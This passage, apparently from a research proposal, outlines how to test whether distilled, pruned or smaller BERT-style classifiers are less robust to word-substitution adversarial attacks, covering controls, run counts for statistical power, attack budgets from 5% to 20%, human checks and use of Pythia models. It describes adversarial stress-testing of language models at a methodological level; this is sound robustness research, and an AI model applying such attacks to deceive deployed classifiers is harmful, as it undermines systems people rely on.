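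Researchers would then train second copies of the two smaller networks on the same text, with BERT-base as the teacher. If both ordinary small networks were less robust than BERT-base by the same amount, weight count would be the likely cause. If only the six-layer one were less robust, the likely cause would be depth. If the distilled copies were less robust than ordinary networks of the same shape, the harm would come from distillation. Testing a magnitude-pruned BERT-base with 66 million weights would show how much of its advantage comes from weights learned in a larger network.

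Each network would need fine-tuning until its own scores level off, since the same number of passes can leave some models further from their best than others. Each would also need many runs. In *Generalization in NLI*, BERT-base's HANS scores had a standard deviation of 4 points under the second training program. With three runs per model, as Du and colleagues used, the difference between two averages would then have a standard error of 3.3 points. Reducing that to one point would take 32 runs of each model.

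The attack should query each model directly and use only texts that all the models classify correctly, so that differences in accuracy on the unaltered texts do not affect the score. Researchers could raise the share of words that the attack may change in steps, from 5% to 20% for example, and compare the models at every step, because a single high limit could push all the scores close to zero. They would need at least two attacks that draw substitute words from different sources, and human judges to check a sample of the altered texts for each model.

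Pythia already includes models of ten sizes pretrained on the same data, so a study could skip pretraining, the step that would take the most compute. Attacking distilled and pruned copies of those models with word substitutions would provide most of the missing comparison.
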